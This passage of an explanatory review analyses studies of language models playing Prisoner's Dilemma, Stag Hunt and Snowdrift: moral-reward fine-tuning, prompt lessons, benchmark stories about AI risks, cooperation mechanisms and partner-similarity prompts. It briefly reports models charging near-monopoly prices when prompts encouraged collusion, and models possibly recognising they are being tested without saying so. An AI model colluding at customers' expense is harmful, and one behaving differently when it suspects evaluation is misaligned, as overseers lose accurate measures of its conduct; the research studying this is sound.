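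Tennant and colleagues scored the models by "moral regret", the gap between the highest moral reward possible in a game and the reward the model received. They plotted the regret without giving the numbers, but the payoffs allow a comparison with fixed rules. The table gives the two players' combined payoff per round when one follows a fixed rule and the other chooses at random.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Highest possible total | Always cooperate | Always defect |
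|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4, 2, 0, 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Not symmetric | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 0, 1, 4, 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

An agent that always cooperates falls short of the highest total by 10% in Chicken, 17% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 31% in Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 88% in Defective Coordination. The welfare version showed the same pattern, doing better in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in the other three games, especially Defective Coordination. Always cooperating, regardless of the payoffs, is therefore enough to explain its results.

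Most of the games also couldn't have revealed such a rule. Against a random partner, no strategy produces a higher expected total than always cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken, and every strategy does equally well in Bach or Stravinsky. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish a model that pursues welfare from one that simply cooperates, and the welfare version failed in that game.

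The same problem would arise with the example payoffs, because cooperating raises the total in all three games whatever the partner does. This holds when T + S lies between 2P and 2R. With R = 1 and P = 0, the limits are 0 and 2, and T + S is 1.0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1.8 in Snowdrift and 0.2 in Stag Hunt. A test of a welfare-trained agent therefore needs at least one game where T + S falls outside the limits. Changing the partner can also help. In the study's Chicken game, a model facing a steady cooperator would have raised the total from 4 to 5 by defecting.

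### Principle, label or position

The norm version's choices depended on what its partner had done, but its results are weaker than this suggests because it also followed the norm in Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs make neither action more cooperative. In Defective Coordination, both players prefer mutual "defection". Two players who followed the norm there and started by "cooperating" would get 1 each for as long as they played, when they could have had 4.

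The model must therefore have identified "cooperation" in these games by something other than its payoffs. It may have used the order of the actions, since "action3" came first in the table, as "action1" had in training. Or it may have mostly copied its partner's last move, which would satisfy the norm in any game under any labels.

A test with reversed labels is evidence against pure copying. Tennant and colleagues returned to the training labels but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperation. The selfish version kept choosing "action2", so it appeared very moral, while the versions trained with moral rewards appeared worse. A model that only copied its partner would have followed the norm, so these models had learned, at least in part, which label to produce.

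The researchers introduced new labels to rule this out, but the models may have treated "action3" and "action4" as the old labels in the same order. When the researchers reversed only the rows or only the columns of the payoff table, most models played much as before. When they reversed both, the selfish version cooperated as often as it had previously defected and looked more moral than the norm and welfare versions. The payoffs were the same in every layout, so a model that based its choices on them would not have changed how it played.

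The habits also appeared in prompts with no payoffs. When told only that they were playing a game with another agent, most of the trained models answered with one of the two labels more than 80% of the time, and the norm version strongly favoured the first. When the prompt also gave the partner's last move, the selfish version was more likely than chance to choose the second label after the partner had chosen the first. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models either applied their learned values to games in general or matched the new labels to the old ones by order. The second explanation seems more likely, since neither label means anything without payoffs.

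The models made very similar choices when sentences replaced the payoff table, so they had not memorised the table's exact form. But their choices moved closer to random when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma without giving payoffs, or described two flatmates who can each clean or wait for the other to do it. The flatmate story may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it is Snowdrift for someone who would rather clean alone than live in a dirty flat.

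The printed test prompts contain another possible flaw. All five describe a previous round in which the model defected and its partner cooperated, and all five give the result as 4 points for the model and 0 for its partner. That is correct only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same moves give 3 and 0 in Stag Hunt, 4 and 1 in Chicken, and 0 and 0 in the other two games. If the models saw these sentences, every test except the Prisoner's Dilemma included payoffs from the training game that contradicted the table above them. The error may be only in the printed examples, and checking the study's public code should settle this.

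The study also has no useful baseline for cooperation before training, because the untrained model rarely gave a valid answer. Asking it to follow the norm or to maximise welfare didn't help. Because every model was trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results don't show whether training on Stag Hunt or Snowdrift would transfer better.

### Were the games too alike?

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) argues that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the models generalised. The prompts were nearly identical apart from the new labels and the numbers in the table, but a test of game transfer should change only the payoffs. The more serious problem is that the same answers scored well in most of the games.

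Less similar tests would not remove that problem, as An and Du's own experiment illustrates. They trained a different model, Qwen-3-4B, on moral scenarios with two possible actions each, and rewarded it for choosing and reasoning according to a given ethical theory. On scenarios it had not seen, its alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores measure how much better its choices fit one theory than the others, not the percentage of correct answers.

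In the test scenarios, however, the first action fitted the deontological view 74.7% of the time and the utilitarian view 58.5% of the time. If the actions kept their order, a model could match the deontological view in about three cases out of four by always choosing the first one. The training and test scenarios also came from the same collection of 680, so An and Du's test has some of the similarity between training and test that they criticise.

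Their point about the length of training is easier to check. Five thousand rounds with one payoff matrix might well turn a flexible response into a fixed habit. Researchers could save copies of the model during training and test each one on the other games. If early copies adjusted to the new payoffs and later ones did not, long training would be the likely cause of the habit.

### From group games to unrelated settings

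*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer between much less similar tasks, from numerical games with no moral language to unrelated interactive settings. After fine-tuning on moral rewards in repeated public goods games, language models took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in those settings. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, a family that includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not have this effect.

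In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied and shared equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes one token gets back 0.4 and gives 0.4 to each of the others. The player loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, whatever the others do, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups.

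The contrast suggests that when agents train only on two-player games, good results in other matrix games, like those of the norm version, may not extend to less similar settings. However, 35% is the largest reduction, and the benefit appeared only when the complexity of the training environment suited the model's ability. A two-player game could also look ineffective because its complexity didn't suit the model.

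The difference may arise because copying the partner is often good enough in a two-player game. In a group there may be no single partner to copy, so an agent has to respond to the group's overall behavior. A two-player public goods game would be a useful control because it would keep the format but remove the group. If the benefit disappeared, the number of players would be the likely cause.

### Training on a stated preference

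Models can also be trained on these games with worked examples instead of rewards. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) worked out the best choices for two kinds of player in economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Homo economicus* cares only about its own payoff, while *homo moralis* also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, by then an older model, on examples of the reasoning and the choices.

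The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who introduced *homo moralis* in 2013, describe its preference with a single number, κ. The player values an action at (1 − κ) times its actual payoff plus κ times the payoff the player would get if the partner chose the same action. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 1.4(1 − κ), compared with 1 for cooperating, so greed disappears when κ reaches 0.29, as does fear. The formula is the same as the one for assortment, with κ in place of r, so the threshold is also 0.29 in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt. An agent that had really acquired this preference, with κ above 0.29, would cooperate in all three games.

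Lu and colleagues used a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They recorded how often a model cooperated when moving first, when responding to cooperation, and when responding to defection. These rates distinguish an always-cooperator from a reciprocator in a single round, which a simultaneous game can't do. The fine-tuned models were more consistent than GPT-4o in this game, in a game about trust, and in one about dividing money.

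Lu and colleagues then tested the models outside these games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both fine-tuned versions preferred a car that saves more lives. The selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the moral version's answers stayed the same. Both results fit the preferences the models were trained on.

In another game, two firms repeatedly set prices. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other, so cooperation between them means colluding at their customers' expense. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o charged the highest prices, close to those of a monopoly. The selfish version charged less and the moral version least, though all three charged more than the competitive equilibrium price. When the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish version charged the equilibrium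 price and the moral version charged significantly less.

The moral version was thus the least cooperative towards its rival, although the formula for *homo moralis* favours high prices when profit is the payoff, because it gives weight to what a firm would earn if both firms acted the same way. The moral version may have taken customers into account, perhaps because the moral language in its training examples influenced it more than the calculations did. Its low prices benefit customers, but they are not evidence that cooperation with a partner carried over.

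### Lessons in the prompt

An agent can also carry information from one game to another without any change to its weights, by reading a summary of earlier play. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this with groups of four language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The final game was always ten rounds of a public goods game in which players could punish one another by giving up some of their own payoff to reduce another player's.

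In the full curriculum, the models first played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player version and a short public goods game, each lasting three rounds. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers placed at the start of the next prompts. The table shows average payoffs in the final game, from about 30 trials per condition.

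| Games before the final one | Average payoff | Standard deviation | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 211.7 | 22.7 | – |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | 52.8 | −6.0% |
| All three, in random order | 182.0 | 39.8 | −14.0% |
| All three, in the planned order | 153.6 | 40.1 | −27.4% |

The 6% loss is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, while the 27.4% loss is nearly seven standard errors. But the size of the loss depends on the baseline. In a separate experiment on communication, groups without lessons averaged 184.4 in what appears to be the same game. Against that baseline, the loss was about 17% with the full curriculum and almost zero with the same games in random order.

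The lessons themselves caused most of the loss in payoff. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same sequence of games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as "consider your options carefully", the average payoff rose from 153.6 to 251.1. This was also 19% higher than in the control group, so even a bland sentence may have affected the results. The study lists a cooperation rate of 0% with both the strategic lessons and the neutral advice, so that measure doesn't reflect whatever made the payoffs so different.

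The models' written reasoning suggests that the lessons did harm by making them pessimistic. In the full curriculum, 62% of the reasoning samples showed what Madmoun and Lahlou call "learned pessimism", compared with under 5% after neutral advice. One model, citing the four-player Prisoner's Dilemma, defected from the first round of the final game to avoid being the only cooperator.

That lesson was right about how selfish players should behave. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to contribute or to pay for punishment in any round, just as they have no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the lesson can lower everyone's payoff when the whole group learns it. The control groups earned more because their members did not all reason in this way.

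The curriculum also began with games in which defection is the equilibrium, and Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that starting with coordination games might have produced a different result. They tested neither human-written lessons nor fine-tuning, so the 27.4% loss applies to one set of lessons and not to training on earlier games in general.

### One word before a Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a much simpler intervention, letting each model in a four-player Stag Hunt send one word before choosing. Sending the word carried no penalty and did not bind the model to any choice. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups made up of two same-family pairs. The older models GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

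Messages can work in Stag Hunt because a player who expects the others to hunt stag does best by joining them. However, a message does not prove what its sender will do. With the example payoffs, a player who intends to hunt hare gets 0.6 if its partner hunts stag and 0 otherwise, so it also has a reason to announce "stag". The models evidently relied on the messages, but no partner in the experiment lied. An agent that had learned to trust every message would do just as well in these groups but could do badly with unfamiliar partners.

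In the public goods game with punishment, by contrast, the same channel raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 when the multiplier was 1.6. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that models that announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480.0. Madmoun and Lahlou describe this as a setting with higher stakes, but it is no longer a dilemma. If four players share the pot equally, each token returns 4/4 = 1 token to its contributor, so a player loses nothing by contributing. Greed and fear are both zero, and players need a message only to settle which of two equally good actions to take.

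The rise in payoffs is also oddly small. Under the same sharing rule and before any punishment, payoffs should be about 51% higher with full contribution than with a contribution rate of 55%, but the reported gain is 5%. Punishment in the groups without messages would lower their payoffs and make the expected gain even larger. Either the groups that contributed everything still punished one another heavily, or the two conditions differed in some other way.

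### Agents that keep learning in the new game

Many deployed agents would keep learning in the second game, so the first game would matter mainly by setting where they start. Suppose self-interested learners finish training on the example Prisoner's Dilemma with a 5% probability of cooperating. If they move to Stag Hunt, they start far below the 50% tipping point and stay in mutual defection. If they move to Snowdrift, a large population recovers to 50% cooperation, while two agents who play only each other end up with one cooperator and one defector.

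Training on Stag Hunt first could leave the same learners cooperating 95% of the time, but this would only delay defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the replicator equation, their cooperation would fall below 50% after about seven units of time and continue towards zero. In Snowdrift, a population would again settle at 50%. Starting with coordination games should therefore have its most lasting effect in games with a tipping point, including a Prisoner's Dilemma that repetition has turned into a Stag Hunt.

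Agents can also carry a learning rule, rather than a fixed policy, from one game to another. In Lee and colleagues' tournaments, the DUOS rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma also played Chicken and Stag Hunt. It still worked, but its large lead over a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma shrank to a small one in Stag Hunt, and in Chicken the naive learner did slightly better. Comparing DUOS only with other shaping methods would not have revealed this decline.

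## How language models behave across the three games

A language model can read the rules of any of the three games and play without further training, so researchers can test one model on all three and compare the results. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) did this with 15 models and 1,535 short stories about risks from AI. On average, two answers from the same model produced the best joint outcome in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, 77% of the Snowdrift stories and 57% of the Stag Hunt stories. A model that did well in one game often did badly in another. GPT-5.2 scored 59% in Prisoner's Dilemma, 91% in Snowdrift and 31% in Stag Hunt, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 18%, 91% and 85%.

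### Stories made from a catalogue of AI risks

The stories are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 entries. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involve several parties, matched each to the games it might fit, and wrote a story for every match. It then graded each story out of 10 for realism and for fit with the intended game, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 on both. This left 490 Prisoner's Dilemma stories, 379 Snowdrift stories (Chicken, in the study's terms) and 317 Stag Hunt stories. The rest cover two games about choosing matching options and a control called No Conflict, in which one action is best for everyone, as in Harmony.

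In one Prisoner's Dilemma story, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development, while a rival state faces the same choice. The minister explains how good or bad each outcome would be, but gives no numbers. A second version tells the same story from the rival's side. The model answers the two versions separately and isn't told who will answer the other one.

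Each story also has a hidden payoff matrix, and the main score is the share of stories in which the two answers together give the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this score is the rate of mutual cooperation, whereas the usual cooperation rate counts each answer separately. On average, both answers were to cooperate in 47% of stories and both were to defect in 32%. If the two answers differed in all of the other 21%, the usual cooperation rate was about 58%.

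A program checked the order of the hidden payoffs, and 1,530 of the 1,535 stories passed. But stories with the correct order can still differ in the sizes of greed and fear, and nobody matched these across the games. The filter also removed 35% of the Stag Hunt stories but only about 2% of those for the other two games. Comparing models within a game is therefore safer than comparing averages across games.

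In Stag Hunt, the instructions given to GPT-5.1 made two hare hunters better off than a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag, so T is below P. Greed is still negative and fear positive, but the tipping point can take almost any value. With R = 10 and S = 0, it is 27% when P = 3 and T = 2, and 67% when P = 8 and T = 6. Cobben and colleagues describe mutual hare hunting as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but of these two examples, that is true only of the second. Readers can judge how hard these Stag Hunts are by calculating the tipping points from the released payoffs.

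### Ties in Snowdrift

The exact payoffs have little effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma score because 2R exceeds T + S in all 490 stories. The study measures the margin as 2R − (T + S), divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the story. This margin averages 0.56, the same as in the example Prisoner's Dilemma. In Snowdrift it averages 0.07, compared with 0.14 in the example game.

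In 61% of the Snowdrift stories, the total payoff is highest when both players yield (mutual cooperation). In another 33%, the total is equally high when only one player yields, and either outcome counts as correct. In the remaining 6%, the total is highest when only one player yields. A pair that always yields can therefore score at most 94%. A pair in which exactly one player yields every time would score 39%, even though it avoids the outcome in which neither yields.

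A second score avoids this problem by measuring whether the worse-off player got as much as possible. In Snowdrift that happens only when both yield. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 97% on this measure but 92% on total payoff, because it loses total payoff points in the stories where one-sided yielding gives the highest total. Grok 4.1 Fast scores 40% on this measure and 54% on total payoff, where it gains from the ties. The two effects cancel out across the 15 models, so the average is 77% on both measures.

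Cobben and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the payoffs GPT-5.1 had chosen. They replaced the payoffs 1,000 times with others ranked in the same order and kept the models' answers. The ranking of the models barely changed, but their scores fell by 8 points on average, entirely because of Snowdrift. Since a quarter of the stories are Snowdrift, scores within that game fell by roughly 32 points. The share of pairs in which both yield doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it is the better figure to compare.

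### Models that cooperate in different games

The table shows seven of the 15 models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, the score equals the rate of mutual cooperation.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift, total payoff | Snowdrift, both yield | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 97% | 31% |
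| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% | 27% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 93% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 40% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 77% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 ranks above Gemini 3 Flash in the Prisoner's Dilemma (seventh versus eleventh) but below it in Stag Hunt (joint twelfth versus joint first). This reversal is too large to be chance. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on 50 stories per game, the standard deviation of GPT-5.2's score was 8 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 in Stag Hunt, and Gemini 3 Flash's scores varied less.

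Scoring answers in pairs exaggerates the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In Stag Hunt, GPT-5.2 chose stag in both answers for 31% of stories, hare in both for 42%, and apparently one of each for the other 27%. It therefore chose stag in about 45% of individual answers, compared with about 91% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In a separate test, GPT-5.2 named the right game 96% of the time, about as often as Gemini 3 Flash. It may be avoiding the worst outcome, which would explain why it almost always cooperates in Snowdrift and often defects in Stag Hunt. DeepSeek V3.2 fits this pattern better because it also defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the Pessimists among the human players in Barcelona did. Qwen3 8B cooperates mainly in Stag Hunt, like the Optimists. Gemini 3 Flash resembles none of the human types. It cooperates in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, which each have one reason to defect, but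 defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has two.

Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 are close together near the bottom in the Prisoner's Dilemma but 59 points apart in Stag Hunt. A test that used only the Prisoner's Dilemma would not have shown this difference.

The models weren't told who their partners were, so Cobben and colleagues could also pair different models by recombining answers they had already collected. Compared with self-play, scores fell by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 7 in Stag Hunt and 1 in Snowdrift. The most cooperative models lost the most. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped 44 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma because many of its new partners defected, and Gemini 3 Flash dropped 22 in Stag Hunt. These pairings don't show whether a model would adapt to a partner it could observe.

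### Adding payoffs and removing the story

Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the score across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift by 10.6 points on average and raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points. Scores fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers then removed the stories and showed only the payoff matrix, with the actions labelled A and B. The averages below cover the 14 models they tested both ways.

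| Game | Story without numbers | Payoffs without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 50% | 3% |
| Snowdrift | 77% | 79% |
| Stag Hunt | 59% | 48% |

Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 98% to zero, while its Stag Hunt score rose from 70% to 90%. GPT-5.2 also fell to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma but remained weak in Stag Hunt, at 40%, so the stories alone don't explain its weakness there.

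The stories probably raise cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they describe harm to people outside the game. In one, two psychiatrists decide whether to pressure patients into a drug trial. In another, two companies decide whether to release systems that could damage power grids. A model that gives weight to harm to the patients or the public may rank mutual restraint above even the outcome the narrator calls best. The story is then not a Prisoner's Dilemma for that model, and the model's answer is weak evidence of how it treats its partner.

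Researchers could distinguish a tendency to help the partner from a tendency to protect the public by writing stories in which cooperation between the players harms outsiders, as when firms agree to keep prices high. The first tendency would lead a model to cooperate in these stories, while the second would lead it to defect.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In reasoning from four models, arguments about total welfare were 21 percentage points more common when the pair reached the best outcome, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common.

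In the version without stories, Llama 3.2 3B probably ignored the payoffs. It fell from 77% to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 79% to 1% in Stag Hunt, and from 100% to zero in No Conflict, where one action is best whatever the partner does, but it rose to 100% in the game that only requires both players to pick the same option. A model that nearly always gives the same letter would produce these results. Without the two control games, Llama's zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have looked like sound strategic reasoning.

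Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 checked 2,666 reasoning traces for signs of this and found them in 0.34%. However, it could read only summaries of the reasoning for half of the ten models, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### A promise to yield

Cobben and colleagues also tested five cooperation mechanisms by adding a few sentences to each story. These sentences name a cooperative action, which in Snowdrift is to yield. They wrote each mechanism in four styles and tested it on six models. Without any mechanism, these models scored 62% across all the benchmark's games.

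| Mechanism | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Message | The other party says that it will cooperate |
| Contract | The other party has signed a binding contract to cooperate |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you cooperate |
| Penalties | You will pay a penalty if you don't cooperate |
| Payments | The other party will pay you if you cooperate |

The mediator helped most, raising the score by 31 points, and contracts helped least, raising it by 3. In Snowdrift, messages and contracts did harm. Both players went straight in 6% of cases without a mechanism, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

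The crashes follow from the payoffs. In the example Snowdrift game, a player who believes its partner will certainly yield expects 1 from yielding and 1.4 from going straight. The promise removes the risk of a crash, which was the only thing that deterred the player from going straight. Both players read the same promise, so both may go straight and get 0 each. Contracts probably caused more crashes than messages because a binding promise is easier to believe.

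A promise to cooperate should work differently in Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Snowdrift. In Stag Hunt, a player who believes the promise has a reason to cooperate, which is probably why Madmoun and Lahlou's one-word messages raised cooperation in that game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff with or without the promise.

The "contract" in this experiment also didn't bind anyone. Each model read that its partner had committed to yielding, but the partner was another run of the same model and could still go straight. If both players had been bound to yield, no crash would have been possible. The 38% therefore shows how models respond to a belief about their partner, not that binding contracts cause crashes.

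Much of the mediator's success probably came from the models' willingness to take advice. A mediator in game theory can coordinate two players by sending them different recommendations, for instance by telling one driver to yield and the other to go straight. Here the mediator advised each player to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such advice leaves every payoff unchanged, so a self-interested player has no reason to follow it. A useful control would be a mediator who recommends the harmful action. If the models followed that advice too, the mediator's success would be weak evidence about cooperation.

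Penalties and payments are different because they change the incentives of the player who reads about them. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, a penalty above 0.4 for defecting makes cooperation the best response to a cooperator. But the amounts in the stories are described only as "substantial", so nobody can calculate whether a given penalty was large enough to do this.

### Mechanisms that change what players can do

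In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built mechanisms with real effects on the game. They tested six models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related dilemmas: a public goods game, a game about trusting an investor, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. They used Stag Hunt as an additional check and did not include Snowdrift. The models received payoffs and neutral action labels, and were prompted to maximise their own points.

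Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time in the four dilemmas. This matches the collapse of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories. The researchers then compared four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players meet a new partner each round and can see that partner's recent behaviour. In a fuller version, they can also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
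- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depends on who else has done so.
- Contracts: players can agree to transfer points to each other depending on what they do.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which one to use. The table gives average payoffs over the four dilemmas, scaled so that mutual defection is 0% and mutual cooperation is 100%. The last column shows the result after a simulation that used a version of the replicator equation to make higher-earning models more common.

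| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection lowered payoffs because defectors earned more than the occasional cooperator. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised payoffs as the models that used the mechanism badly became rare. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for the reputation mechanism, where partners change every round.

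Giving the models more information about reputation made them cooperate less. This is surprising because players need to know why someone defected to tell a cheat from a player punishing one. The models may have struggled to use the longer histories, since cooperation under reputation also tended to fall when they saw more past rounds.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to hunt stag in the Stag Hunt check. GPT-5.2 also scored low in the other benchmark, which used different payoffs and prompts. Most mechanisms corrected this, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B still failed when they could write contracts. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, so a contract adds complexity that the players don't need.

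Tewolde and colleagues prove that all their mechanisms except the simpler version of reputation can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, as long as players in the repeated versions are likely enough to meet again. They didn't test Snowdrift, but the proof covers mutual cooperation there because it gives each player 1, compared with 0.70 in the mixed equilibrium.

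In the example Snowdrift, a mediator could yield for both players if both delegate to it, so that each gets 1. If only one delegates, the mediator goes straight on that player's behalf, and the other player can get at most 0.4 by yielding. Neither player then gains by refusing to delegate. A mediator that only gives advice cannot do this, because a player who expects its partner to follow the advice to yield can get 1.4 by going straight.

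The proof shows only that cooperation is possible, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the modified dilemmas. The mechanisms are equally good in theory, but they captured between 23% and 80% of the gain. A test in Snowdrift might rank them differently again, since each player may hold out for the other to yield.

### Telling a model that its partner is similar

Two copies of the same model often make the same choice, and a player that knows this may reason differently. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each score. The payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

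When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change coming before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 was erratic, cooperating 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

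The difference reflects a long dispute in philosophy between causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what its choice causes. Since that choice has no effect on its partner's, defection is best even against an exact copy, and this is how GPT-5.4 mini reasoned. Under evidential decision theory, a player also treats its choice as evidence of what its partner will do. If the two think alike, the player's cooperation is a sign that its partner will cooperate too.

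Kundu and colleagues use the second view to define a new kind of equilibrium. Both players start with the same strategy, and one considers switching. It expects its partner to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to keep the original strategy. The original strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise the player's expected payoff. With b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with b = 1 the players choose the strategy that is best when both use it.

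In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that switches to cooperation expects a payoff of 2b instead of 1, so switching is better when b is above 50%. With the example payoffs, switching changes the expected payoff by 1.4b − 0.4, so the threshold is 29%, the same as for assortment. The models broadly followed these calculations. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as the theory predicts. When the researchers increased the benefit of a partner's cooperation enough to lower the threshold to 20% or less, three of the five models tested almost always cooperated once the score reached 10–30%.

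In Snowdrift the condition is stricter, because a player can consider going straight occasionally rather than always. Suppose both players always yield in the example game, and one considers going straight occasionally. It would gain 0.4 each time it went straight. But its partner would also go straight more often, by b times as much, and the player would lose 0.6 each time the partner did. Crashes would be too rare to matter, so always yielding is an equilibrium only if b is at least 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%.

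Kundu and colleagues used a harsher game, in which a crash costs each player 10 points, going straight against a yielding partner earns 1, and yielding alone loses 1. In the ordinary mixed equilibrium, players yield 90% of the time, and most models started close to that rate. Given almost any similarity score, they yielded every time. The new equilibrium condition gives nearly the same result, with players yielding 97% of the time at a score of 50% and more than 99% at a score of 90%. Because players already yield 90% of the time in the ordinary equilibrium, this game leaves little room for similarity to help and is a weak test of whether it works in Snowdrift.

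The exception came at a score of 0%, when Gemini 3 Flash yielded only 70% of the time and Gemma 4 31B never yielded. They reasoned that a completely different partner would do the opposite, so going straight was safe. But both players see the same score, so two copies of Gemma would both go straight and lose 10 points each. As with the promise to yield, each player mistakenly relies on the other to give way. Their reasoning also depends on reading "0% similar" as "opposite", when it could equally mean "unrelated".

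In Stag Hunt, the models often cooperated without any signal, so a high similarity score could raise cooperation only slightly. A low score made them less willing to hunt stag, presumably because they were less sure that their partner would join them. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at every score below 80% than when it was told nothing about similarity. A designer who honestly announced low scores could therefore reduce cooperation in Stag Hunt, though the same scores would do no harm in a Prisoner's Dilemma where everyone already defects.

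The wording also affected cooperation. When the researchers described the same scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma as percentages of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating. Gemini 3 Flash's behavior hardly changed.

A similarity score is useful only if it predicts what the partner will do in the game, but most of the models didn't take this into account. Kundu and colleagues told them that the scores came from various sources, such as moral dilemmas, science questions and personality tests, and the source made little difference to how the models played. Some scores supposedly measured agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score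 was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to the others, so a partner could exploit them by making up a high score.
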